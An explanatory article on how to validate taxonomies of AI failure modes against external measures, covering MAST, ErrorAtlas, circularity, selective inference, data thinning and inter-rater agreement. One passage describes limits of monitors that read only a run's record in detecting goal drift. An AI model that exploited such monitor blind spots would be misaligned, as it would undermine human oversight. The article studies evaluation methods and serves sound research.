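# How to validate a taxonomy of AI failure modes against measures not used to build it

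## What a taxonomy of AI failures claims and how it can be tested

A failure taxonomy is a set of named categories for the failures of an AI system, with rules for assigning each failure to a category. Researchers build taxonomies from records of failed runs, from the literature or from deliberate attacks on a system, and then usually report how often each category occurs. Developers use these percentages to decide what to repair, and product teams use them to choose between models. Both uses assume that the categories mark real differences between failures. The percentages cannot support that assumption, because any set of labels would produce them. Testing it requires evidence that was not used to make the categories, such as whether failures with different labels respond to different repairs, or whether the labels predict results on independent tests.

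An agent, which is a language model that works in steps and can call tools such as a search engine, can get a factual question wrong in different ways. In one run, the model lacks the fact and guesses. In another, it writes a search request that the search engine cannot parse, receives nothing and guesses. A benchmark scores both runs as zero, but most people would put them in different categories because they would expect a better-informed model to fix the first failure and software that catches malformed requests to fix the second. An experimenter can test this prediction by applying both repairs to both kinds of failure.

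Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, ran an experiment of this sort in which they varied the model and, separately, the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, feeds back results and limits its actions. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, the small model Qwen3.5-9B scored 10.7% with a minimal harness and 5.0% with the richest one, while the stronger GPT-5.6-sol scored about 69% with either. Changing the harness did help with malformed actions. On a question-answering task with search, one set of written instructions led the small model to repeat malformed actions until it ran out of turns, which lowered its score by 22 points. When the harness returned each malformed action as an error message, the loss disappeared, and 215 of the 221 failures that turned into successes did so after such a message.

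The same team labelled individual failures before looking at any outcome, wrote down which repair each label should favour, and replayed the failures under the alternative repairs. Execution errors favoured a richer harness, and failures of knowledge or reasoning favoured a stronger model, as predicted. Failures labelled "procedural" should have favoured a written skill but showed no clear preference for it, which a reader could not have known from the label's wording.

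### How researchers build the categories

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is the best-documented example of how such a taxonomy is built, and several later papers apply or extend it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) started from 150 traces. A trace is the full record of one run, including the system's messages, tool calls and results, and these averaged more than 15,000 lines. They came from five systems in which several language-model agents, with roles such as programmer and reviewer, divide a task among themselves. Six experts each spent over 20 hours reading the traces. They used grounded theory, a qualitative research method in which readers begin without hypotheses, label what they observe, keep comparing new cases with old ones, and stop when further material yields no new labels.

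Three annotators then independently applied the draft to five traces, discussed their disagreements, and rewrote definitions or added, merged and deleted modes. After three such rounds, covering 15 traces in all, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. (Kappa measures agreement between two raters, corrected for the agreement expected by chance; 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.) The resulting taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups. "System design issues" include repeating finished steps and losing the conversation history. "Inter-agent misalignment" includes withholding information from another agent, and "task verification" covers stopping too early and checking results badly or not at all. To label more traces than people could read, the team used an LLM judge, a language model that grades or labels the outputs of an AI system. With the definitions and some worked examples in its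 prompt, the judge agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.77, and the team used it to label 1,642 traces from seven systems.

An earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, reported 18 modes in four groups, from four annotators and a similar number of tasks. Revising categories in this way is part of the grounded theory method, but it means that the number of categories and the boundaries between them reflect both patterns in the traces and decisions by the people who read them.

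Other researchers have a model read the failures. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, ErrorMap, in which an analyst model receives a question, a wrong answer and, where available, a reference answer and correct answers from other models. The analyst model lists the steps that a correct solution needs, finds the first major error and writes a short label for it. A model then groups the labels into categories, batch by batch, and assigns each error to one. The method produced the 17 categories of ErrorAtlas, including "factual error" and "tool/API usage error", from roughly 7,000 failures sampled from 83 models on 35 datasets. The grouping step uses only the labels, so it puts together failures that a model described in similar words, whether or not they arose in similar ways.

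A taxonomy can also start from theory, usually a model of how the system is built. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, drew 15 modes from published work and sorted them by position in the processing pipeline into failures inside the model's reasoning, failures of input and context, and failures in the surrounding software. An invented fact falls in the reasoning group and an invalid tool call in the software group. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) combines this approach with a study of failed runs and sorts failures by whether they appear in the run's reasoning, control flow or action. Sorting by stage helps an engineer decide where to look first. It is weaker evidence of where a failure began, because one faulty step can cause others and the visible symptom may appear much later.

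*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) merges over sixty categories from existing taxonomies in 27 papers into six clusters. MAST's modes were among those categories, so any resemblance between the clusters and MAST does not independently confirm either. Other categories come from collections of red-team findings. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make an AI system fail, and analysts then group the successful attempts, for example by technique or by resulting harm. The contents of these collections depend heavily on what the attackers chose to try.

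### Four claims and the evidence for each

Authors who publish a taxonomy may claim that raters can apply it, that it covers the failures, that it is useful, or that failures in different categories have different causes or respond differently to interventions. An intervention here is a deliberate change to the model, its prompt, its tools or its training, made to see whether a failure goes away. Authors often don't distinguish these claims, though evidence for one may barely support another.

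Reliability is the degree to which independent raters assign the same category to the same failure. It should be measured on traces that the raters have not discussed. In a partial test of this kind, Cemri and colleagues had human annotators apply the finished MAST definitions to two systems not used to build the taxonomy, and the annotators reached a kappa of 0.79. Agreement can be much lower for other categories. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, defined a category for mathematical reasoning in which a model notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers of eleven languages agreed with a model inspector almost perfectly on whether answers were correct (kappa 0.932) but hardly at all on whether this category applied (0.093). Two separate rounds of human raters agreed with each other at 0.659 on the cases they could decide. Reliability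 therefore depends on the raters and instructions as well as the category, and a kappa for one combination is weak evidence about another.

Some taxonomies make the rater's task harder by requiring a judgment about cause before a label can be chosen. When an agent team drifts away from an answer, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) may label the failure as unstable decision-making or as failed recovery, depending on the part the drift played in it. Even perfect agreement between raters would leave a taxonomy's other claims untested. Raters could agree perfectly on whether a trace has an odd or even number of lines, but we would not expect to learn anything from that label.

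Coverage is the share of failures that fit a category in the taxonomy. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues put it at 95.2% for ErrorAtlas, with one error out of 7,049 left in the "other" category. This is a lenient test, because the categories came from the same errors and a broad category such as "logical reasoning error" can absorb nearly anything. New kinds of system provide a harder test. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that keep their own private information instead of sharing a workspace. It found failure modes with no counterpart in MAST, and did not find three MAST modes that presuppose a shared process. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one of three case studies, in which agents seeking consensus settled on a midpoint, did not fit any single MAST mode cleanly. Neither result refutes MAST, whose developers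 say they do not claim to cover every failure pattern.

How useful a taxonomy is depends on its purpose. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used their method to describe how two versions of a model differ, and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro made markedly fewer computation errors than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Cemri and colleagues used their taxonomy, MAST, to choose changes to two systems, and some of the changes raised the success rate. Such an improvement shows that the change worked, but a developer might have thought of it without the taxonomy. The most direct evidence would come from comparing people who have the taxonomy with people who have only the traces, to see which group finds better repairs or finds them sooner.

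The remaining claim is that the categories differ in cause or in response to intervention. Developers rely on this claim when they use the frequency tables to set priorities. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of identifying causes, noting that information may be missing from a conversation because an agent withheld it, an agent ignored it, or the system lost it. They support their distinctions with low correlations, between 0.17 and 0.32, among the three groups of modes, but low correlation is weak evidence for this claim. Suppose a faulty stopping rule makes some runs end too early and others repeat themselves indefinitely. The two failures would seldom occur in the same run, so they would look distinct even though they had the same cause. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026), a survey of qualitative methods, classes MAST as a description of patterns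 that adds no explanation beyond the observed data, which seems a fair account of what reading traces can provide.

*Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (2026), an audit of modules in one agent system, presents one of the few taxonomies that state in advance what should repair each category. It defines five classes of failure by where the fault lies, not by the symptom, and rates the prospect of repair for each. For instance, the prospect is good for a working algorithm that a plumbing fault has cut off from the output, but only moderate for an algorithm with broken mathematics. The audit carried out three repairs in those two classes, one of them partial. The prospects for the other three classes are still predictions.

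### Validity and external measures

A taxonomy of AI failures is valid to the degree that evidence supports the claims made about what its categories mean and what they can be used for. Validity depends on the specific claim, so the same taxonomy may be valid for summarising a benchmark but not for choosing repairs.

The standard account of how to establish validity without an agreed measure to compare against comes from psychology. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955) considered tests of attributes such as anxiety, which no single observation defines. They called such attributes constructs and argued that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws linking it to other constructs and to things people can observe. An investigator uses the network to predict which groups should differ, which measures should correlate and what should change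 after a treatment, and then tests those predictions. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, so validation requires an extended argument and cannot be reduced to one coefficient. "Planning failure" and "information withholding" are constructs in this sense, because no instrument measures them directly and the evidence for them comes from what else they correctly predict.

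Testing such predictions requires an external measure, which is a variable that nobody used to define, discover or revise the categories and that someone records without knowledge of them. Without one, an investigator risks circularity, because agreement is partly guaranteed when the data, variables or judges used to test the categories also shaped them. Whether a variable qualifies depends on the procedure. *UniACE* (2026), a benchmark, uses a model to classify failed runs and gives that model the written reasoning from the scoring of the task, so task scores cannot serve as an external measure for its labels. In one analysis, Cemri and colleagues used a better procedure and withheld the outcome from the LLM judge before comparing labels with task success, but the sample was small. In the system ChatDev, failure to recognise when to stop occurred in 10% of failed runs and in no successful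 ones; the reported percentages are consistent with two runs out of twenty against none out of ten.

Withholding a run's outcome does not help if the failure mode's definition already contains it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to a different set of agents and found that "incorrect verification" separated failed from successful runs better than any other mode. For one model, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The paper describes this mode as an agent wrongly validating erroneous output. A successful run has less erroneous output to validate, so part of the gap follows from the definition.

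Adding more judges cannot replace an external measure when all of them read the same trace. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Ineliminable Anchor* about monitoring whether a system has drifted from its goal. If two runs leave identical records but differ in the fact at issue, any monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, and will be wrong about one. Their example is a bibliography entry, since real and invented references can look the same and only a search of the literature can tell them apart. The argument also applies to causes of failure. A model that never learned a fact and a model that learned it but failed to recall it may write the same wrong sentence. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to ask another question, change the prompt or examine activity inside the model.

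### Useful groupings and real boundaries

A grouping can be useful without marking a real boundary. For example, a company may find it useful to sort failures by the team that handles them, even if the same defect appears in several categories. For validation, a boundary between categories is real if the failures on either side also differ in something outside the definitions: their cause, the repair that works or what happens later.

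In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) distinguish the failures people observe, the categories researchers choose, the underlying failure modes those categories are meant to approximate, and the interventions engineers can deploy. They concede that nobody has independently measured how faithfully the categories track the underlying modes. They also argue that one intervention usually covers several categories. For example, giving a model a Python interpreter can remove errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and dates. If it removed all four equally well, and no other intervention affected them differently, naming them separately would only make the taxonomy easier to read.

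A category-by-intervention interaction, in which the advantage of one intervention over another changes from category to category, would indicate a boundary between categories. Suppose a stronger model repairs 60% of missing-fact failures and 60% of malformed-call failures, while a richer harness repairs 20% of each. Both interventions work, but the results give no reason to keep the categories separate. If the harness instead repaired 5% of the missing-fact failures and 70% of the malformed-call failures, the distinction would be justified, because the better repair would depend on the category. In each category, the matched intervention, which is the one the taxonomy predicts will work best, would beat the mismatched one. Such a finding is limited to the interventions and systems compared. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the stronger model repaired the most failures in every category,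 and the case for separating execution errors came from comparing the harness with the other available repairs.

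## How categories can seem confirmed by the data that produced them

If a researcher uses a measurement to divide failures into two categories, the categories will differ on that measurement whether or not the failures form distinct groups. Suppose a developer has 100 failed runs and one measurement of each, such as the logarithm of the trace's length, and that these values come from a single normal distribution (a bell curve), so the data contain no distinct groups. The developer splits the runs at the mean and names the halves "long-run failures" and "short-run failures".

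The average of the upper half of a normal distribution lies √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations above the mean, and the average of the lower half lies equally far below it, so the two categories differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. The standard deviation within each half is also smaller, at √(1 − 2/π), or about 0.6, of the original. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, which with 50 values in each category is 0.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50), or about 0.12. This gives a t of about 13, and anything above 2 usually counts as significant. But the test assumes that the groups were formed without reference to the values, and the developer formed them by splitting those values. Almost any sample of 100 values from a normal distribution, split this way, would give a similar result.

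A second variable unrelated to the first, such as the hour each run started, has an expected difference of zero between the halves, so as an external measure it gives no false support to the categories. Suppose a third variable, the number of tool errors, correlates with trace length at 0.5. Its expected difference between the halves is 0.5 × 1.6, or about 0.8 standard deviations, with a t of about 4. This difference is real, and new runs would reproduce it, but it comes entirely from trace length. A cut at any other point would also have produced two groups with different numbers of errors, so even an association with an external measure does not prove that there is a boundary between the categories.

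The further test is whether the category predicts anything beyond the continuous variable. The developer can fit a regression in which the number of tool errors depends on trace length and also on the category:

errors = a + b × length + c × category + noise

The coefficient c measures a jump at the boundary. In this example its expected value is zero, because a run just above the mean length should have about as many errors as a run just below it. A jump would suggest that something changes at the boundary.

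This test needs either a large jump or many runs, because category and length correlate at 0.8, which makes their effects hard to separate. For an 80% chance of detection, the jump would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations with 100 runs, or about 0.25 with 1,000. The test can also give false positives. If errors rise with length along a curve, a straight line fits badly and the category accounts for some of the misfit. If the recorded variable is a noisy measure of what the raters saw in the trace, their labels may add information about the same continuum without marking a break in it.

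### Forms of circularity

The simplest form is to test categories on the data that produced them. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorted a model's reasoning, rather than its failures, into 15 clusters, which an LLM then named. A human annotator wrote a title and description for each cluster from examples, without seeing the LLM's version. Eight pairs matched exactly, six matched partly and one disagreed, which the paper calls "strong validation of category quality". But the annotator received the examples already grouped, so the agreement shows only that the names fit the clusters. The two halves of the split normal sample would pass the same test, since two people shown them would probably both write "long" and "short".

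Reusing data can also make an intervention appear to help one category and harm another. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes researchers who find no overall effect of a treatment on a population of neurons, divide the neurons by their activity before the treatment, and then find that the subgroups respond differently. The same thing can happen with an AI benchmark. Suppose every task has a 50% chance of success on any run, and a developer runs each task four times. Tasks with at most one success go into a "hard" category and tasks with at least three into an "easy" one. On those runs, the hard tasks average 20% and the easy tasks 80%. The developer then makes a change that has no effect and runs everything again. Both categories now average 50%, so the change seems to have helped the hard tasks and harmed the easy ones. A fresh set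 of runs without the change would reveal the mistake, because both categories would average 50% there too.

In other cases the test uses new data but measures the same variable under another name. If a taxonomy defines "looping" as repeating finished steps, the repeated steps will make looping runs use more tokens than other runs of the same task. This association will hold in every new sample, but it won't explain why the agent loops. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* distinguishes circular analysis of noise, in which a result repeats accidents of the sample, from circular analysis of knowledge, in which a result repeats what was already known, and warns that both are easy to miss. Collecting more data removes only the first kind. Finding the overlap between "looping" and token use requires comparing their definitions.

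Validation can be circular when the same LLM judge supplies both the failure labels and the outcome measure. Suppose a judge tends to treat long answers as evasive. It labels them "avoids the question" and also gives them low scores for helpfulness. The category then predicts low helpfulness, but both results come from the judge's bias against long answers. Running the judge again will not reveal the problem if the bias is stable. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges. Two of them, both in commercial use, gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again (test-retest reliability above 0.95) but were strongly influenced by the order in which they saw the answers.

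Researchers can reduce this risk by comparing LLM judges' ratings with people's. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), a software engineering study, LLM judges rated taxonomies that other LLM-based methods had generated. Before relying on the judges, the researchers had two people and five candidate judges rate the same 11 taxonomies on 12 criteria. Three of the judges agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other, at 0.588 on a chance-corrected scale, and the researchers dropped the other two. This check helps guard against a quirk of one model, but it offers less protection against preferences that people and models share, such as a liking for neatly worded categories.

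A judge can also influence its own evaluation when its labels determine which cases people check. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which sorts claims that models make about users into four classes, compared its judge with a human annotator on 100 claims from each class, as labeled by the judge. Kappa was 0.863 in one comparison and 0.900 in the other. Equal samples make the judge's precision easy to compare across classes, but they can hide how many members of a class it misses. If 5 of 100 sampled claims in a class are mislabeled, the judge looks accurate. But if it put 9,000 of 10,000 claims in that class, the same error rate means 450 wrong labels, which could include most of the true members of a rarer class.

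The person assigning the labels may also know the outcome, as in the UniACE benchmark. In a study of repairs, the outcome to conceal from the labeller is the result of the attempted fix. A labeller who knows that a plain retry succeeded will be tempted to write "temporary tool fault", and one who knows that three prompts failed may write "missing capability". The labels will then match the repair results very well because those results influenced the labels. This influence is more likely when the trace is ambiguous, since the labeller has little other evidence.

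### Categories defined by their repairs

In an extreme case, a team could label every failure that a better prompt fixed as a "prompt failure" and then report that better prompts fix all prompt failures. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, the audit of 25 modules in an agent system, raises a subtler version of this problem. Its auditors experimented on 11 of the modules and on one from a second system, then sorted those 12 interventions into five classes of failure. The paper claims this taxonomy "predicts repair cost".

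The evidence comes mostly from two successful repairs, both in the class of working algorithms cut off by a plumbing fault. A planner solved 2.8% of 36 tasks as shipped, 64% after one round of repairs and 100% after a second. Reconnecting a discarded computation in a controller cut its error by 52%, but in a single run on a task chosen to suit the mechanism. Both repairs were among the 12 interventions that the auditors sorted into classes, so the class's "good" repair prospect largely summarises results they already had. The auditors had noticed real computation in both modules when they read the code, which counts in their favour. They had also predicted that one round of repairs would be enough for the planner, and they report that they were wrong.

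For another class, the prediction follows from the definition. "Definitional absence" means that a module lacks the operation its name implies, as when a causal reasoning module never computes the effect of an intervention. The paper says that such a module cannot be repaired by patching and needs a new implementation. It is hard to imagine a result that would contradict this, because any patch that supplied the missing operation would count as a new implementation. The boundary with the class of disconnected modules is also flexible. The paper predicts that disconnected modules will be easy to rewire, but it describes those that ignore their input's content as definitional absence "in disguise". A module that proved hard to rewire could therefore be reclassified as definitional absence instead of counting against the prediction.

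The paper also says that the classes correctly predicted repair prospects in the second system. The auditors traced the fault there to a missing dictionary entry, which looks easy to add, but they did not add it. The experiments' 61 criteria, written in advance, also do not settle whether the classes predict repair prospects. Fifty-three were confirmed, but they mainly concern how individual modules behave, such as whether a score changes when a module's content changes. A direct test is still possible, because 14 of the 25 modules had no experiment. The auditors could assign each of these to a class, give the modules to programmers who do not know the classes, and record how long each repair takes.

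Researchers can also revise categories until raters agree. Each revision responds to disagreements in the latest batch of traces, so the final agreement partly measures how well the definitions fit those traces. Choosing the highest-scoring version inflates agreement further. If five wordings each have a true kappa of 0.70, and a small sample measures kappa with a standard error of 0.10, the best of the five will score about 0.82 on average. For MAST, agreement on the two systems not used to build it is therefore a better guide than the higher figure at the end of the revisions. In Beesetty's second round of human rating, the two raters worked from a short definition and never saw each other's labels, so neither could adjust to the other.

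Revising a taxonomy to raise agreement between raters can improve it by clarifying vague definitions, but it also favours distinctions that are easy to see in a trace. If raters cannot tell whether a model never learned a fact or failed to recall it, merging those two categories will raise agreement, even if the failures need different fixes.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have studied the problem closely because brain imaging makes it hard to avoid. A scanner records activity in around 100,000 small volumes of the brain, called voxels, and researchers usually select a few for detailed analysis. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues use "double dipping" to mean using the same data set for both selection and analysis. This distorts the results unless the test statistic would be independent of the selection criterion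 if there were no real effect.

They demonstrated the distortion with scans of people who viewed pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the scans to select voxels that differed between conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the type of object and the judgment task with over 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%. The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant.

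The faulty analysis used the test runs to help choose the voxels, so its final step only looked like a proper test on held-out data. A failure taxonomy has the same weakness if its authors read all the traces while choosing categories and only afterwards set some aside for testing.

Using the same data for selection and testing can bias results even when the selected effect is real. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. To define the region, they selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, then compared A with B in the same data. Voxels with chance increases under A were more likely to be selected, so the comparison favoured A. The difference between A and B was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, when about 5 would be expected. By analogy, a taxonomy can identify a real group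 of failures and still exaggerate how much they differ from the rest.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 (42%) of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. Another 20 papers gave too little information to tell. The researchers did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortions may be small and a paper's argument may not depend on the affected result. They advise analysing all the data without selection where possible, and otherwise either showing that the selection is independent of the test or running the test on independent data.

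### Testing clusters on new data

Statisticians can analyse this problem exactly for clustering algorithms, which group items by similarity. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated 2,000 data sets, each with 100 observations on two features and no real groups. They used an algorithm to form three clusters in each data set, then tested whether two of the clusters had different means. The standard test produced far too many small p-values. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) explains that the algorithm forces the clusters apart, and the test then detects that separation.

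Splitting the sample, as many researchers would, did not solve the problem when Gao and colleagues tried it. They clustered one half of the observations, assigned each observation in the other half to the cluster of its nearest neighbours, and ran the test on the second half only. The test still failed badly because the assignments used the same features that the test then compared.

In the split normal example, for instance, the developer can use the mean trace length from 50 runs to divide 50 new ones. The cut-off is independent of the new runs, but every run above it is still longer than every run below it. The halves still differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, and t falls only to about 9, because there are fewer runs. Held-out data would help if the developer tested something not used to assign runs to the halves, such as whether a particular repair works.

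New traces are therefore not enough to validate a failure taxonomy. If raters assign the traces to categories by reading the transcripts, comparing the wording of those transcripts across categories tests the categories on the same text used to assign them. Asking a second model to read the transcripts and describe how the categories differ has the same problem.

### Remedies and their limits

The most widely applicable remedy is to test the categories on variables that were not used to create them. An investigator can classify failures from their transcripts, then test the categories against data on repairs or the model's answers to new questions. This works for categories made by people, models or algorithms, and requires no assumption about the distribution of the data. But the investigator still has to check that the new variable doesn't measure the same thing as the old one under a different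 name. The categories may also be associated with the new variable because the failures vary along a continuum, so a claim that a boundary exists still requires the regression with a continuous term.

Freezing the labels means fixing the definitions, the instructions and the version of any LLM judge, then labelling the held-out traces and storing the labels before anyone sees the outcomes. This prevents the outcomes from influencing the categories, but it cannot remove an overlap already present in the definitions. If the team revises a category after seeing the outcomes, it needs new held-out data to test the revision. The held-out traces must also be independent of those used to build the taxonomy. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) points out that splitting a sample of dependent observations, such as a time series, does not produce independent parts. Twenty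 runs of the same task are likely to share their difficulties, so holding out whole tasks is safer than holding out individual runs.

Selective inference allows a researcher to use the same data for clustering and testing by correcting the p-value. The corrected test considers only data sets in which the algorithm would have found the same two clusters, and asks how often chance alone would separate them this much. In the version by Gao and colleagues, the p-value is

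p = P(φ ≥ d | φ ∈ S)

Here d is the observed distance between the cluster means, φ is the distance that chance would produce if the true means were equal, and S is the set of distances at which the algorithm would return these same clusters. In one of their examples, the observed distance is 4, and the algorithm returns the same clusters at any distance above 2.8. The p-value is the share of chance distances above 2.8 that are at least 4. To make the calculation practical, the method also holds other features of the data fixed, which can reduce its power to detect real differences.

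The correction requires an exact description of how the clusters were formed. The original method covers hierarchical clustering, in which an algorithm repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. Its exact p-values assume normally distributed data with a known variance. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends the approach to k-means, another common algorithm, and *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) provides valid p-values for every merge. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) covers clusters formed after a neural network has compressed the data. The network must be fixed and trained on independent data, because otherwise its training becomes part of the selection, which the theory does not cover.

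Selective inference cannot correct a taxonomy like MAST or ErrorAtlas, because no comparable description exists for six experts discussing traces or for an LLM merging labels in batches. Even where it applies, a significant result may not indicate a boundary between clusters. The method of Gao and colleagues treats each observation as a true value plus noise and tests whether two clusters have the same average true value. If some runs really are longer than others, the averages differ and the test should detect the difference, even if the lengths form a continuum.

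Data thinning splits each observation instead of the sample. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to split a value into independent parts that add up to the original. If a trace contains ten tool errors, for instance, the researcher can toss a coin to assign each error to a first or second count. If the number of errors follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events, the first count carries no information about the noise in the second. The researcher can then cluster the traces on the first count and test the clusters on the second.

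Thinning can also help decide how many categories the data support. In simulations with a known number of clusters, Neufeld and colleagues found that when they reused the same data, the fit improved with every added cluster, so it could not be used to choose the number. With thinned data, the average fit was best at the true number, whether that was 4 or 10.

The method depends on assumptions that records of AI failures may not meet. Tool errors often cause further tool errors, so their number may not follow a Poisson distribution. For normally distributed data, the researcher must know the variance of the noise. If the assumed variance is wrong, the two parts have a covariance of ε(1 − ε)(σ² − σ̃²), where ε is the share of the value given to the first part, σ² is the true variance and σ̃² is the assumed one. Suppose the data contain two real groups of equal size, each with a variance of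 1, and their means are 2 apart. The variance of the whole sample is then 2. A researcher who uses that figure and divides each value evenly will create a correlation of about −0.33 between the parts within each group. The researcher should use the variance within the groups, but finding it requires knowing which observations belong together. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) calls this "a circular problem".

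A single success or failure cannot be thinned, and neither can a single category label. But if a developer runs the same task ten times, they can thin the number of successes by randomly splitting the runs into two sets of five. They can then use one set to decide whether the task belongs in the "hard" category and the other to measure how hard it is.

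## Agreement between people and models applying the categories

Frozen labels may still be wrong. If raters assign categories almost at random, every labelled group will contain much the same mixture of failures, so no repair, independent test or measurement inside the model will show much difference between the groups, even if the categories are real. High inter-rater reliability removes this obstacle, but it does not show that the labels are right. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) compares raters to witnesses. It is hard to know what happened when witnesses contradict each other, but witnesses who agree may still be wrong because they share a prejudice.

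### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. This share can be high by chance, especially when one label is much more common than the others. Two raters who each apply a label to a random 5% of failures will agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement, and Aₑ is the agreement we would expect if each rater had kept the same label counts but assigned the labels at random.

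Beesetty published a table showing the calculation. A model and a human each read 142 wrong answers to mathematics problems and decided whether each one showed "Compositional Collapse", in which the solver notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it.

| | Human: yes | Human: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Model: no | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

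The model and the human both said yes to 38 answers and both said no to 34, so they agreed on 72 answers and Aₒ is 0.507. The model said yes to 66.2% of the answers and the human to 36.6%. By chance, both would say yes 0.662 × 0.366 = 24.2% of the time and no 0.338 × 0.634 = 21.4% of the time, so Aₑ is 0.457. Kappa is (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.09, which means they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance. Kappa is low partly because they said yes at different rates. At those rates, it could not have exceeded 0.46 even if the model had said yes to all 52 answers the human said yes to.

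Correcting for chance can also make a high percentage of agreement look less impressive. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people marked which of 17 error codes applied to each run of an agent. They agreed on 86.8% of these decisions, but kappa was only 0.472. The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 75%, which two raters would reach if each marked about 15% of the codes at random.

### The "Compositional Collapse" study

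Beesetty set out to measure how often language models fail in this way. Twelve models attempted 22 word problems, built from eight templates and translated into eleven languages, though not every problem appeared in every language. This gave 2,316 usable answers, of which 1,546 were wrong. A fixed inspector model, Claude Sonnet 5, received each question, the correct answer and the model's response, and quoted any evidence it found for three categories: Collapse, "Reasoning Drift" (a late error that spreads through the rest of the solution) and "Format Instability". A program then checked the categories in a fixed order and assigned each failure to the first one with any evidence. It put failures with no evidence into a fourth category.

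Beesetty first checked for Collapse, which was the most common category in every model. But 50.1% of the failures had evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift together. When Beesetty checked for Drift first, it became the most common category in eleven of the twelve models. Across the six possible orders, the share of failures labelled Collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. The low figure counts failures with evidence only for Collapse, and the high figure counts every failure with any evidence for it. Either definition could be reasonable, but a reader who saw one of these percentages would not know that a programming choice had produced it.

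Native speakers of all eleven languages then read 179 of the answers. They agreed with the inspector about which answers were correct but, as the table above shows, not about which failures were Collapses. The category might have been too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or the inspector might have been applying it badly. To find out which, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language rate the same 142 failures without seeing the earlier labels. The second group marked 21 failures as unclear. On the other 121, the two groups of people agreed at 0.659 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.79), while neither agreed with the inspector above 0.094. Counting every unclear response as a yes lowers the agreement between people to 0.467, still far higher than either group's agreement with the inspector.

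The inspector's instructions explained most of the gap. They differed from the human instructions in four ways: the definition also covered details that a model had "invented", the inspector had to look for evidence of every category in every answer, it had no worked example, and it had to judge against the reference answer. Beesetty gave the same model the human instructions word for word. On the 106 failures that both the model and the people could decide, the model's agreement (kappa) with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the agreement between people. The model labelled 44.3% of these failures Collapse, against about 41% for the people. Its agreement with its own earlier labels was only 0.197, so a team that rewrites its judge's prompt needs to measure kappa again. Because the experiment changed all four features at once, it cannot show which mattered.

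Beesetty also found that the inspector had blamed models for errors in the test. In two problems, Ibrahim owns dogs that each have "13 puppies with spots", and the task is to find the percentage of all the puppies that have spots. The correct answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots on Ibrahim's 702 puppies, so the text supported an answer of 99 out of 900, or 11%. None of the twelve models gave the reference answer in either language, and the Bengali responses generally reported 11%. Among 32 of these failures, the inspector labelled 27 as Collapse, while the two groups of people gave that label to 4 and 8. One reviewer noted, unprompted, that the model had treated the puppies as unspotted "because spots were not mentioned."

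Over the whole human sample, the inspector used the Collapse label 1.81 times as often as people did, but the ratio fell to 1.17 without the two puppy problems. Agreement on individual failures remained poor (kappa 0.180), so the translations explain much of the difference in rates but not the low kappa. A second model judge would probably not have exposed the error, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the inspector's task, agreed with the inspector at about 0.33 and with neither group of people above 0.09.

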